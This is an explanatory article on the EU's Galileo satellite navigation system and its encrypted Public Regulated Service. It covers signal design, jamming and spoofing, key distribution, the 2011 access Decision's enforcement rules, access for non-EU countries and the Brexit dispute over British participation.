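# Galileo's encrypted government signal and the EU's power to instruct the system in a crisis

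## What Galileo is and why it has a signal for governments

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system, the counterpart of the American GPS. Its satellites broadcast timing signals that a receiver uses to calculate its position and the time. The EU owns the system, civilian bodies run it, and anyone with a suitable phone can use most of its signals for free. The Public Regulated Service (PRS) is an encrypted signal reserved for users, such as police or armed forces, whom a government or an EU institution has authorised. Governments want it for times when the ordinary signals fail, so EU law sets out who may use the PRS and who may give orders to the system's operator when security is at stake.

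### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite carries atomic clocks. An onboard instrument uses their timing to generate the signals, according to *New brain for Galileo* from the European Space Agency (ESA), which designs the satellites. A receiver uses each signal to read the navigation message, which includes the satellite's orbit and clock data, and to measure how long the signal took to arrive (the ranging measurement).

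The receiver measures that time using the ranging code, a long sequence of pulses that the satellite broadcasts in step with its clock. The receiver generates its own copy of the sequence and shifts it until the two line up. The size of the shift gives the travel time, which is multiplied by the speed of light to get the distance. Galileo satellites fly 23,222 km up, so the signal takes at least 77 thousandths of a second to arrive.

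There is a complication. The clock in a phone is cheap, and an error of one millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 metres. Receivers therefore treat their own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i* the measured distance is

Pᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

where (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) the receiver's, c the speed of light and b the clock error. With four unknowns the receiver needs four satellites. Galileo's fly in three orbital planes, an arrangement that keeps at least four of them in view from any point on Earth, as the Croatian magazine Bug reported in *Aktivirana dva nova satelita Galileo*. Solving for b also gives the receiver very accurate time, which is why banks and other businesses that never move anywhere depend on satellite navigation too.

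### Jamming and spoofing

A signal from that height is very faint when it reaches the ground, and a modest transmitter nearby can drown it in noise. This is called jamming, and it makes the receiver lose the satellites and show a poor position or none. Spoofing is the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals, which a receiver processes as if they were real. The receiver then reports a false position or time, possibly without warning the user. GPS World's *Galileo OSNMA authentication service now operational* lists transport, finance, energy and the emergency services among the sectors at risk.

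The Bulgarian news agency BTA reported in autumn 2025 that around 40% of civil flights in Europe cross areas where satellite navigation is jammed. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for defence and space, told *The Times* that Moscow routinely jams both Galileo and GPS from the ground, according to *Războiul nevăzut din spațiu* by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24.

Extra signal power helps against jamming. Spoofing is harder to counter, because the ranging codes and message format of an open signal are published so that manufacturers can build receivers, and a forger can use them too. Since 24 July 2025 Galileo has offered a partial remedy, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets a receiver check that the navigation message came from Galileo. The check does not cover the signal's travel time, so a forger who passes on a genuine message with altered timing can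 still shift the computed position.

A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, is meant to close that gap with encrypted ranging codes. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast it for two hours during Jammertest, a yearly exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya where the authorities deliberately jam and spoof signals. Receivers there and in a Dutch laboratory used the encrypted signals to fix their positions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. Formal validation is due in 2027.

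### Why Europe built its own system

Europe could have kept using GPS, which is free, but GPS is a military system controlled by the US Department of Defense. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the signal that civilians received, which showed Europeans that a foreign defence ministry could make their navigation worse at will. *Nowy dokładniejszy system nawigacji Galileo wprowadza Europa*, a Polish business article published by Forsal.pl in May 2026, still bases the case for Galileo on the possibility that the Pentagon might switch GPS off or disrupt it. The article puts EU spending on Galileo at over €19 billion between 2003 and 2027.

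Guerric Pont, who heads Galileo's exploitation at the EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA), argued in early 2026 that Europe's economy must not depend on third parties. He added that engineers had made Galileo interoperable with GPS from the start, so a receiver can use satellites from both systems together. Both remarks appear in Inside GNSS's *European Space Community Aiming High in 2026* (2026), a report on that winter's space conferences.

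Galileo has not yet made Europe fully independent. The system lost its Russian Soyuz rockets when Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2024, with no Ariane rocket available, its satellites flew on the American company SpaceX's Falcon 9. Europe's armed forces are further from independence. Major General Isaac Crespo Zaragoza, head of the Spanish Space Command, said at the Brussels conference in January 2026 that European forces still rely heavily on GPS. Spain had no military equipment in the field that used the PRS, chiefly because work on the terminals was unfinished.

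### The services, and how the PRS differs

At an industry event in 2026 two EUSPA managers, de Simoni and Simon (2026), in *Galileo*, set out the following services.

| Service | What it provides | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Service | Position and time | Anyone, free |
| High Accuracy Service | More precise positions | Anyone, free |
| OSNMA | Proof that the navigation message is genuine | Anyone, free |
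| Search and Rescue | Location of people in distress, and a reply that their signal has arrived | People with distress beacons |
| Public Regulated Service | Encrypted position and time, with higher robustness and availability | Users with government or EU authorisation |
| Emergency Warning (in testing) | Authenticated disaster alerts from public authorities | The public |
| Signal Authentication (in testing) | Proof that the ranging signal is genuine | Anyone, free |

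An ESA page from before 2011, *Galileo services*, already described two planned PRS signals with encrypted ranging codes and encrypted data, under controlled access, for users who need high continuity. The signals sit in two radio bands, around 1,575 and 1,279 MHz. Galileo's civil signals use these bands too, but engineers shaped the PRS so that most of its energy falls to either side of the civil signal. This separation lets a government jam the open signals around, say, a summit or a battlefield and lose less of its own.

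A secret key determines the PRS ranging code. A receiver without the key cannot generate the matching copy that it must line up with the incoming signal to measure distance. An attacker without the key cannot forge the signal either, but can still record the real one and rebroadcast it. The resulting delay can cause a wrong position, though this method gives the attacker far less freedom than forging an open signal.

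Encryption does not protect the PRS against jamming. The PRS relies on its signal design and on good receivers for that, and a strong enough transmitter at close range will still defeat it. The trade journalist Mitchell (2026), in *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services*, describes the PRS as a signal that stays available under tougher conditions. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011) (the 2011 access Decision) goes further, requiring the PRS to ensure continuity for its participants "even in the most serious crisis situations". Nobody has yet tested this in regular service, since the European Commission's *Request for a language waiver* (2026), dated 5 August 2026, still described the start of PRS operations as "upcoming".

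Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, argued in January 2026 that a secure signal like the PRS might have prevented some recent incidents. That may be true for military aircraft and ships, but the argument is weaker for the airliners in the 40% figure, because an airline can't get a PRS receiver unless a government authorises it as a user. Ordinary aviation has to rely on the two free authentication services, which help against spoofing but do little about jamming.

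### "A civilian system under civilian control"

EU institutions have long described Galileo as a civilian system under civilian control. The preamble to the 2011 access Decision defines this to mean that Galileo was built to civilian standards and requirements and that the Union's institutions control it. Each member state that takes up the encrypted Public Regulated Service (PRS) decides for itself what to use it for, including security purposes. On this reading, the principle allows an army to use PRS receivers but not to have the authority to alter the broadcast. GPS, by contrast, is operated by the US Space Force.

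The wording suited a period when civilian space operations were, as Euronews (2026) put it, shy about their ties to the military. Officials now discuss these ties openly. Kubilius promotes the PRS as a system "our soldiers can rely on", and EUSPA (2026), announcing a reorganisation, named defence users among those it will serve around the clock. *European Space Forum Breaks New Ground* (Gutierrez, 2026) reported that many participants at the Brussels forum were asking how Europe can build space systems that survive a conflict. The Commission's planned "Space Shield" would pool national capabilities with EU assets including the PRS (The Brussels Times, *EU launches secure satellite network, pooling military capacities for shared use*, 2026), but Germany, France and five other states insist that military satellites remain a national matter (La Lettre, *Space Shield*, 2026).

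How much of the 2011 definition survives this is debatable. Benedikta von Seherr-Thoss, who directs peace, security and defence at the EU's diplomatic service, wants designers of European space systems to include defence requirements from the start. If they do, "based on civilian requirements" will no longer describe new satellites very well. The other half of the definition, control by the Union's institutions, is the half that matters for who commands the system in a crisis. It does not depend on the design and could continue unchanged.

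### Who owns, manages and operates it

The work is spread over several bodies, and their names recur in every rule about the PRS.

The EU owns Galileo. The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages and funds the programme on its behalf. ESA, a separate intergovernmental organisation with its own membership, leads the design and development of the satellites and ground systems and places contracts for major upgrades on EUSPA's behalf.

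EUSPA is the EU agency that provides Galileo's services and is responsible for the system's operation. Contractors do much of the daily work, and EUSPA is negotiating a contract worth up to €2.6 billion for service operations from 2027 to 2036. Two control centres, at Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany and Fucino in Italy, manage the satellites and their signals.

The Galileo Security Monitoring Centre (GSMC), which EUSPA also operates, monitors the system's security from two sites, Saint-Germain-en-Laye near Paris and San Martín de la Vega near Madrid. It is the operational link between the authorities responsible for PRS security and supplies them with keys. The Security Accreditation Board, a body within EUSPA, decides on security grounds what may enter service. For example, it cleared the newest satellite on 23 July 2026. Companies also need its authorisation to make PRS receivers.

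The Council and the High Representative have a role in Galileo but do not run it day to day. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, approves agreements that let countries outside the EU use the PRS, and can instruct the operator when security is under threat. The High Representative, who heads the EU's foreign and security policy, proposes these instructions to the Council.

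### The scale of the system

ESA has ordered 38 first-generation satellites and says all but four had been launched by October 2026. Forsal.pl counted 29 active satellites in May 2026, the month the first of the newest pair received its clearance. ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) puts the number of users at more than five billion, counting smartphones alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used a different count in a September 2026 speech, "more than 4.5 billion devices", as reported in The Brussels Times' *Satellites shape security and commerce as EU intensifies space investments* (2026). Every smartphone on sale in the EU's single market can receive Galileo, and railways, shipping, farms, financial timing and rescue services also use it.

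These numbers overstate the effect of a Galileo outage on a typical phone, which also receives GPS and would lose some accuracy before it lost its position. The effect would be worse for users who chose Galileo for something GPS does not provide. A vessel that checks its position with OSNMA, as some did in a Black Sea trial with the Romanian border police, would lose that check. PRS users would be worst off, because they would be turning to the encrypted signal after the open ones had stopped working.

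ESA has ordered 16 second-generation Galileo satellites, with the first launch planned for 2028. Operators will be able to reprogram the new satellites' signal generators in orbit and have them broadcast signals that do not exist today. On the present satellites, the range of signals is largely settled before launch.

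## Which EU states may use the signal, and how keys enforce the rules

The 2011 access Decision, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted on 25 October, sets the rules on access to the PRS. Parliament had backed the text that September by 556 votes to 71, with 30 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Global navigation satellite system (GNSS)* (2011). The Decision's legal basis is the treaty article on trans-European networks, which the EU also uses for railways and power lines. This makes it ordinary EU law, so the Commission supervises how states apply it and the Court of Justice can rule against a state that breaks it.

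### Who has a right to the signal

Article 3 gives every member state, the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), the right to "unlimited and uninterrupted" access to the PRS anywhere in the world. Member states do not have to apply or show a need. Each state and institution decides for itself whether to use the PRS.

The Decision distinguishes PRS participants from PRS users. A participant is a state, institution or other body with access to the service. A user is a person or organisation that a participant has authorised to own or use a receiver. If the Netherlands gave receivers to its coastguard, the Netherlands would be the participant and the coastguard the user.

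Each state decides which categories of residents, people on official duty abroad (such as soldiers or embassy staff), and companies and public bodies established on its territory may become users. It also decides what they may use the signal for, including security. One government could equip its fire brigades and electricity grid operator while its neighbour kept the PRS for special forces, without either needing the other's consent. Both would have to follow the common minimum standards, the security rules for national authorities, when organising users and setting access rights.

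The Council, the Commission and the EEAS can authorise only categories of their own staff. EU agencies have no right of access. Frontex, the border agency, could become a participant only as far as its tasks required and under an administrative agreement with the Commission. Non-EU countries and international organisations need agreements with the Union.

Article 14 allows the Commission, EUSPA, ESA and Galileo's operators to have PRS receivers, each within limits, because they have to handle PRS technology to build and run the system. ESA, for instance, may have them for research, development and the roll-out of infrastructure.

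### Why one careless state endangers the others

The satellites broadcast the same PRS signals to everyone. A Finnish border guard's receiver and a Portuguese frigate's receiver must generate the same secret ranging codes, so both contain, or can obtain, the same secret. Anyone who extracted it from a single receiver could use the service and generate counterfeit signals that other receivers would accept as genuine.

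According to the preamble to the Decision, the member states are jointly responsible for the PRS because other users may suffer when one user breaks the security rules. Although each state decides alone who gets a receiver, all of them therefore bear the risk if it chooses badly. Most of the Decision's other rules are meant to manage that risk.

### How a key reaches a receiver

Every state that uses the PRS has a competent PRS authority, which obtains keys from the GSMC, Galileo's security centre, and distributes them to users such as soldiers and police officers. The authority first sorts its users into groups, which the GSMC needs in order to manage the service, and decides the access rights of each group or user. It is also responsible for the security of the receivers and for assessing the risks to them.

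The groups matter because they make it practical to shut someone out. Engineers have a standard way to do this in broadcast systems. Suppose the satellites use a secret K to generate the ranging codes for a certain period, and the centre has given each user group j its own key Gⱼ. The centre can send K to group j in encrypted form, written E(Gⱼ, K), which only receivers that hold Gⱼ can decrypt. If a receiver in group 3 goes missing, the centre chooses a new secret K′ and sends

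E(G₁, K′), E(G₂, K′), E(G₄, K′), E(G₅, K′), …

with no message for group 3. Once the satellites switch to K′, the missing receiver stops working. So do the other receivers in group 3, until the authority has given them a new group key.

Smaller groups limit the disruption when a receiver is lost, but they require more messages. With 10,000 receivers in 50 groups of 200, the centre sends 49 messages to shut out one group, and the loss of one receiver interrupts the service for 199 others. With 500 groups of 20, it sends 499 messages and interrupts the service for 19 others. Giving every receiver its own key would spare all the others but would take 9,999 messages.

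The PRS's real scheme is secret and may work differently. Still, under any scheme of this kind, whoever distributes the keys has the technical means to exclude a group, or every group belonging to one state. Whether anyone has the legal power to do so depends on the enforcement rules.

The receiver's security module stores the keys and carries out the calculations that depend on them. Designers normally build such modules to resist being opened or copied. The Decision treats the modules as more sensitive than the receivers. An agreement with a non-EU country may allow its companies to make PRS receivers, but never the modules.

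The GSMC already does this work, ahead of the formal start of the PRS. EUSPA's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes a validation campaign in which the centre tested the service with the national authorities, the EEAS and the company that operates Galileo's services. The campaign ended in October 2025 and included a handover between the French and Spanish sites, which showed that one can take over if the other fails. The centre also has targets for how quickly it must respond to requests for access, but EUSPA classifies both the targets and the results.

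Member states also check how the centre handles keys. A special body of their representatives, under the Security Accreditation Board, examines how Galileo's managers account for, store, distribute and dispose of PRS keys. It met twice in 2025 and followed up on the recovery plans from earlier audits.

### National authorities, and how states can share the work

A state that uses the PRS must designate an authority on its own territory, notify the Commission and pay the costs. The same duty applies to a state that hosts a maker of PRS receivers, even if it never uses the signal. Any other state must still name a point of contact for reports of radio interference with the PRS.

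A small country may not want to do every task itself for a few dozen receivers. Article 5 therefore lets states delegate particular tasks to another state by mutual consent, or carry them out together, as long as they tell the Commission. They may not delegate tasks that involve exercising sovereignty over their territory. Luxembourg could plausibly ask Belgium's authority to pass keys on to users in Luxembourg, but it probably could not let Belgian officials enforce the rules there.

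EUSPA can give national authorities technical help. It can also act, on request, as the competent authority for the Council, the Commission, the EEAS, EU agencies and international organisations, but not for member states.

This arrangement gives EUSPA overlapping roles. It operates the centre that issues the keys, may receive them on behalf of an EU institution, and helps the Commission audit competent authorities. If the Commission chose EUSPA as its own competent authority, EUSPA would help to audit itself. The Decision has no rule for this. The national experts who examine key handling are a partial safeguard because they answer to the Security Accreditation Board, which decides independently of EUSPA's management.

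### Who may make receivers, and where they may sell them

A company that develops or makes PRS receivers or security modules needs authorisation from the Security Accreditation Board and must be established in a member state that has a competent PRS authority. That authority monitors whether the company follows the Board's decisions and the common minimum standards, and the authorisation is reviewed at least every five years. Article 7 lets a government commission receivers from companies in other member states.

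The Board can withdraw an authorisation "at any time" if the company breaks these rules. The Decision does not require a warning period or a prior recommendation. Withdrawal stops a company from making receivers, but it does not switch off those already in service. The keys for those receivers still depend on the national authorities that manage the users.

According to EUSPA, 172 bodies held authorisations in 2025, and the Board granted 25 new ones and renewed 12 that year. That is a large number for a service that had not started, which suggests that industry expects demand. It is a weaker guide to how many receivers are in use, since a body may hold an authorisation for development work or for a component. European companies have built PRS receivers, though, and showed all of them together for the first time at an event for the Board's fifteenth anniversary, where they demonstrated some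 live.

Exports of PRS equipment, software and technology are restricted more tightly than exports of most sensitive technology. The Decision's restrictions apply whether or not the items are on the EU's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence for export. PRS items may leave the Union only for a country or organisation that has an agreement on PRS access, or for a Galileo ground station abroad whose host country has an agreement covering it. Hosting such a station does not make a country a PRS participant, even though the station contains PRS equipment.

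Licensing remains national, with each state applying the EU's conditions to its own companies. The competent PRS authority works with the bodies that control exports in its country.

### Standards that few people may read

All of these duties refer to the common minimum standards. An annex to the Decision lists the subjects the standards cover, including user groups, access rights, key distribution, security incidents, the protection of receivers, exports, and the data and voice links between the authorities and the GSMC, but it contains only headings. The Commission put the content into a separate decision, which it adopted on 15 September 2015, almost two years after the deadline for states to apply the rules on national authorities.

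The Commission chose not to publish that decision. The British government explained why to its parliament in the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum on European Union Legislation* (2015). The text was sensitive, and some details could have harmed the EU's position in negotiations with outside countries. Only people with government authorisation to access the PRS would see it, and only the parts relevant to them. The Commission considered the case unique and stated in the preamble that it set no precedent.

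Austria disagreed and wanted the Commission to publish everything that was not classified, according to its statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Decision of 15.9.2015 supplementing Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2015). Its main objection was that an unpublished rule does not bind individuals or companies, so it could not see how a national authority could make them follow it. Austria did not block the decision, but it asked for a solution before the PRS went into operation.

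The British memorandum gives a partial answer by describing the standards as applying to member states and to manufacturers and users who voluntarily accept them. An authority can make acceptance a condition of receiving keys or a manufacturing authorisation, so a company that later breaks the standards also breaks a condition it agreed to. This does not help against people who never asked for permission, such as an employee who copies PRS documents or a dealer who buys a stolen receiver. Against them a state needs published national law, and Article 15 requires each state to set penalties for breaches of the national provisions it enacts under the Decision.

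Rules for daily use came much later. By August 2026 the Commission and the national authorities had drafted a decision on how states will use the PRS from its first operational phase, and a committee of member states had voted for it. The Commission wrote that the decision describes how states get access to "the common pool of PRS resources", but did not explain the phrase. It may mean that part of the system, perhaps the number of user groups or the capacity for sending keys, is limited and that states have to share it. EUSPA's description of the GSMC as enabling access "within the limit of the system design" gives this reading some support. If so, "unlimited" in Article 3 means that nobody may refuse a state access, and the operating rules set how much of the system each state can use.

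Translation then delayed the draft. It has 36 pages at the EU's lowest level of classification, "restricted", and 57 at the next, "confidential". The Commission did not have enough vetted translators or secure rooms in Brussels to translate them, and the Council's services could not do it either. The Commission therefore asked the states with a PRS authority to accept a translation of only the three-page decision, with the rest left in English. The waiver would be valid only if all of them agreed, so a single government could delay the rules for everyone.

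Trade journalist Wall reported in *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* that the start of the service had moved from 2025 to 2026 because some paperwork was unfinished, although the satellites and ground equipment were ready. That paperwork may have included the operating rules.

### What happens when a national authority breaks the rules

The Decision's enforcement rules are a compromise between the Commission and national governments. In March 2011 the governments agreed on a draft, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) along with the Commission's disagreements. The two sides differed mainly over who would write the detailed rules and who would check them.

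A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council, either of which can block it. For an implementing act, a committee of member states votes on the Commission's draft.

| Issue | What the Commission wanted | Council draft, March 2011 | Decision as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on national authorities | A power to audit and inspect | No new power, since existing security rules were enough | Commission audits or inspects, with help from states and EUSPA |
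| Leaks of classified PRS information | Specific rules | No new rules, for the same reason | Commission assesses the damage and recommends a remedy |
| Common minimum standards | Delegated acts | Standards in the annex, with implementing acts for the details | Delegated acts for the standards, implementing acts for technical detail |
| Duration of the delegated power | Indefinite | Three years, renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects | Five years |
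| Time for states to prepare | Six months | Three years | Two years for the rules on national authorities |

The Commission got the audits it wanted. Parliament and the Council also added a procedure, absent from the March draft, for authorities that fail to meet the standards.

Every three years, each competent authority reports on its compliance to the Commission and EUSPA, and the Commission reports to Parliament and the Council, including on serious violations. If the Commission finds that an authority does not comply, it may issue a recommendation after consulting the state concerned. The authority then has three months either to follow the recommendation or to propose changes and carry them out in agreement with the Commission. If it still does not comply, the Commission must inform Parliament and the Council and "propose appropriate measures".

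The Decision does not define these measures or set a deadline for adopting them, and neither Parliament nor the Council has to act. Before that, the Commission "may" issue a recommendation but does not have to, and it can take as long as it likes to gather information first. The three months are the only fixed period in the procedure, and they protect the authority as much as they put pressure on it.

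If classified PRS information reaches someone who should not have it, the Commission informs whoever produced it, assesses the damage and sends the responsible authorities a recommendation. The authorities must tell the Commission without delay what they have done or intend to do, but they are not obliged to follow the recommendation.

Under general EU law, the Commission can also bring a state before the Court of Justice for failing to meet its obligations. The Court can order interim measures in urgent cases and fine a state that ignores a judgment. But such cases usually take years, and evidence about classified key handling would be awkward to present in court. Court action would work better against a state that refused to set up an authority than against one whose authority was losing keys.

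Under the 2011 access Decision, the GSMC, EUSPA and the Commission have no power to cut off a member state's keys, and the GSMC cannot judge whether a state deserves them. Under Article 5, national authorities must obtain their keys from the GSMC, which Article 6 describes as an interface between those authorities, the Council, the High Representative and Galileo's control centres. The GSMC must also inform the Commission of anything that might disrupt the PRS.

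The unpublished standards cover key distribution and security incidents, so they probably include a procedure for replacing stolen keys, which might interrupt a state's access for a time. They are much less likely to include a power to exclude a state as a punishment, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to Parliament and the Council. A delegated act can fill in the details, but it cannot take away a right that the law itself grants without conditions. In its statement, Austria welcomed the title of the 2015 text, which made this clear by describing the standards as "supplementing" the Decision.

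The Council could act outside the Decision's own procedure in two ways. Article 10 leaves the Council free to take security measures that affect the PRS, including a state's access to the signal. The treaties also let the Council suspend some of a member's rights, but only after all the other governments have found a serious and persistent breach of the EU's basic values. The EU has never done this, and the process would be far too slow for a security emergency.

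Governments had a good reason to leave out a cut-off. A state that equips its navy with PRS receivers needs to know that its partners cannot switch them off during a quarrel over budgets or migration. If Brussels could do so, governments would have the same worry about Galileo that they long had about GPS.

The harm that choice could do depends on why an authority fails. A careless authority has good reason to improve, because a compromised signal would hurt its own forces too. Audits, advice from EUSPA and pressure from other governments may well be enough. But if a government deliberately passed PRS secrets to a hostile power, the strongest response under the Decision would be a recommendation, a three-month wait and a proposal to Parliament and the Council, while the centre kept supplying the keys.

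The firm sanctions apply to companies and users. A company can lose its authorisation at once, and a user can lose access whenever its own authority decides. The Decision requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but leaves their content to national law, so whether a state seriously penalises its own officials or a favoured manufacturer depends largely on that state.

### How states have applied the rules

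There seems to be no public count of competent PRS authorities. The European Commission planned to translate its 2026 operating rules into the languages of the member states that had set one up, which suggests some had not. A state without an authority keeps its right under Article 3, but has nobody to collect and distribute its keys.

Governments have given the job to different bodies. Estonia chose the State Infocommunication Foundation, which runs secure communications for the Estonian state. The United Kingdom, then still an EU member, had set up its authority by October 2015 within the existing budget of its space agency, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. The UK wanted a share of the manufacturing as well as access to the signal.

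In Czechia the task belongs to the national cyber security agency, NÚKIB. Its web page on the subject lists no Czech laws, only the EU's 2011 access Decision and two EU regulations from 2010 and 2013. The EU replaced both regulations in 2021. A Czech company could not learn from the page how to apply for a receiver or what penalty it would face for losing one.

The only public compliance figures concern EUSPA itself. In its report for 2025, EUSPA rated its own handling of PRS equipment and information as 96% compliant and 4% partially compliant, against a target of 95% and 5%. The figures measure how well the agency follows its agreement with the Commission under Article 14, which allows it to have PRS technology for its work on Galileo. EUSPA did not publish the requirements behind the percentages or say which ones it had only partly met.

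The figure is EUSPA's own assessment, but the agency also reports to the Commission every quarter on its PRS information, all movements of PRS equipment and the associated keys, and any security breaches. During 2025 it trained its staff in handling PRS information at least once a month, and replaced a cumbersome procedure for deciding who needs to see that information with an online system. These practices suggest a careful organisation, but an outside auditor might have scored it differently.

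EUSPA's tasks until 2027 include helping the Commission audit national authorities. However, the results in the PRS chapter of its 2025 report cover only the agency's own work, not how member states handle their keys, and the chapter mentions no audit of a national authority that year.

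## How countries outside the EU get access or are refused it

The Commission can audit a member state's PRS authority and, as a last resort, take the state to court. It has neither power over countries outside the EU. The EU therefore has to get countries such as Norway or the United States to agree by treaty to protect PRS secrets before it gives them a key.

### Two agreements, and a part no outsider may make

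Article 3(5) of the 2011 access Decision requires a third country to conclude two agreements with the Union before it can use the PRS. The first sets out how the two sides exchange and protect classified information, with protection at least equivalent to that in the member states. The second sets the terms on which the country may use the PRS. An international organisation such as NATO would also need both agreements.

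The EU negotiates such agreements under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council authorises the talks and decides whether to sign and conclude the result. Agreements on classified information belong to the common foreign and security policy, where governments normally decide unanimously, so a single government can block an agreement. A PRS access agreement would more naturally fall under the 2011 access Decision, which is ordinary EU law. A qualified majority of governments could then approve it, and the European Parliament would have to consent. No country appears to have concluded a PRS agreement yet, so this reading is untested.

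In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU justified admitting outsiders as a way to promote European technology worldwide. They also told negotiators to take full account of democracy, human rights and the United Nations Charter, and asked the Commission to study whether to charge for the service, including whether to charge third countries.

Only the member states and three EU institutions have the right to "unlimited and uninterrupted" access, so a third country would have only the access its agreement granted. It would also have to set up and pay for a competent PRS authority under the terms of that agreement.

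A non-EU country's companies could make PRS receivers if its agreement with the EU allowed it, under conditions at least as strict as those for companies in the EU, but they could never make the security modules that hold the keys inside each receiver. The country's army would therefore have to buy the most sensitive component from a European supplier and trust it. America's allies accept something similar with the military GPS signal, because only manufacturers approved by the US government may make its security devices.

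The EU could suspend a non-EU country's access to the PRS. The treaties let the Council suspend an international agreement, and negotiators could write the grounds for suspension into the PRS agreement itself. A non-EU government that equipped its navy with the PRS would have to accept that risk. The member states did not include a similar cut-off for themselves when they drew up the access rules.

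### Britain before the break

The United Kingdom was the first member state to become an outside country under these rules. As a member, it had supplied about 12% of Galileo's budget, or £1.2 billion by the usual estimate, and British firms had won around 15% of the contracts by value. Surrey Satellite Technology, of Guildford, built the navigation payloads for 34 satellites, which generate and broadcast the signals, including the PRS. The British arm of the IT company CGI worked on the system's security software.

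In 2018 the UK government wrote the 2011 access Decision into British law through new regulations. Its *Transposition note for Decision No 1104/2011/EU* matches each article of the Decision with a provision in the regulations. The regulations prohibited anyone from using, developing, making or exporting a PRS product without a licence or the written consent of the Secretary of State. As the "compliance authority", the Secretary of State could grant a licence only if the applicant met the Decision's requirements.

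Officials could enter premises, demand documents, and inspect and seize equipment. If they found a breach, the authority could issue a compliance order, go to court, seek forfeiture of the goods or revoke a licence. These were civil measures, and the note lists no prison sentences. Even so, the regulations met Austria's objection to the unpublished EU standards, because a published ban also binds people who never applied for a licence.

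Britain probably had one of the most complete sets of national rules of any member state at the time. It was due to leave the EU in March 2019.

### What London and the Commission wanted in 2018

The Commission started treating Britain as a future non-member more than a year before it left. In January 2018 it wrote to the British government that continuing to share sensitive information about the PRS could compromise the system's security for years after Britain left. That month it also moved the GSMC's back-up site from Swanwick, England, to Spain, because a country outside the EU could hardly host a centre that distributes the keys. Airbus, which ran Galileo ground control work in Portsmouth, said it would move the work to Toulouse.

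Michel Barnier, who negotiated Brexit for the EU, set out the Commission's position in May 2018. Britain could keep using the encrypted signal as a third country once the necessary agreements were in place, but British companies could not help develop the security-sensitive parts of the system. Barnier pointed out that the member states, including Britain, had adopted these rules together.

In a paper published the same month, the British government said it would stay in the programme only if it had assured access to the PRS signal and British firms had the right to compete for the security work on equal terms. It argued that its armed forces could not depend on the signal unless it understood how the system was secured. It also estimated that excluding British industry would delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the EU up to €1 billion more.

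The two positions overlapped more than the public quarrel suggested.

| What Britain wanted | What the 2011 access Decision allows a third country |
|---|---|
| Use of the PRS by its forces and emergency services | Yes, with both agreements |
| Assured access | Only as far as the PRS agreement promises it |
| Manufacture of receivers | Possible, if the agreement includes it |
| Manufacture of security modules | No |
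| Knowledge of how the system is secured | No right, though an agreement could provide for some exchange of information |

### Uniform rules against a capable partner

The Commission's best argument is about accountability. A leak in one country can harm users in all the others, so member states accept audits and the authority of the Court of Justice, which gives their partners some means of correcting a careless government. After Brexit, Britain would accept neither. A supplier outside the Union might also have to obey its own government in a dispute, for instance over an export licence for modules that European armies needed.

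Norway and the United States had also expressed interest in the PRS. If Britain had obtained the right to make security modules, the Commission would have found it hard to tell them that the ban was absolute.

The British replied, in effect, that leaving the EU would not suddenly change their engineers, vetting or secure sites, and that they would protect PRS secrets as carefully as before. The EU was also losing one of Europe's two largest military powers as a user, although British and continental troops would go on serving together in NATO. If a Dutch ship has the encrypted signal and the British ship beside it does not, heavy jamming can leave only the Dutch ship with a reliable position.

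This argument is persuasive on competence but not on accountability. The member states had to consider how they would correct a British failure in 2030 or 2040, under a government nobody could predict. An agreement could have provided for inspections and arbitration, but negotiating one would have taken time, and neither side was inclined to make concessions during Brexit.

Parliament and the Council had written the ban on making modules and could have amended it for a former member, but they chose to keep a single rule for all outsiders. The January letter is harder to defend, because Britain was then still a member, with a full right of access under Article 3, and was still paying.

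The UK was a party to the negotiation when it estimated the cost to the EU, and later events have not confirmed its estimate. The PRS is running late, but Wall blamed the latest delay on unfinished paperwork. Replacing British suppliers may have caused some of the earlier delay, though nobody seems to have published a figure.

Britain's insistence on understanding the system is also hard to reconcile with its use of GPS. British forces have relied for decades on a military signal that the United States controls, with security devices that British firms do not design. Britain had a much closer intelligence relationship with Washington than it could expect with Brussels, which explains some of the difference. But the PRS would have been a second signal alongside GPS, and a back-up does not need to be as trustworthy as the system it backs up. Britain gave up this back-up because it refused to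 be only a user with no part in setting the terms.

### The withdrawal and the abandoned British system

Theresa May, then prime minister, ended the dispute at the end of November 2018 by announcing that Britain would not use Galileo for defence or critical national infrastructure. She said she could not let the armed forces depend on a system they could not be sure of. Her science minister, Sam Gyimah, resigned over her Brexit deal and cited Galileo as a warning of how the EU would treat Britain in later negotiations.

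In August the government had already set aside £92 million for an 18-month study of a British satellite navigation system. Estimates of the cost of building one ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion, at least two and a half times what Britain had put into Galileo. In September 2020 ministers closed the programme, after spending more than £60 million, and asked officials to look for cheaper ways to provide positioning and timing from space. British forces continued to rely on GPS.

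Under the trade deal of December 2020, Britain kept a place in Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, but not in Galileo. At the same time, the two sides signed an agreement on exchanging and protecting classified information. Britain therefore has the first of the two agreements that Article 3(5) requires and lacks only the one on PRS access. The security and defence partnership that Britain and the EU signed in May 2025 provides for dialogue on space but does not grant access to the signal.

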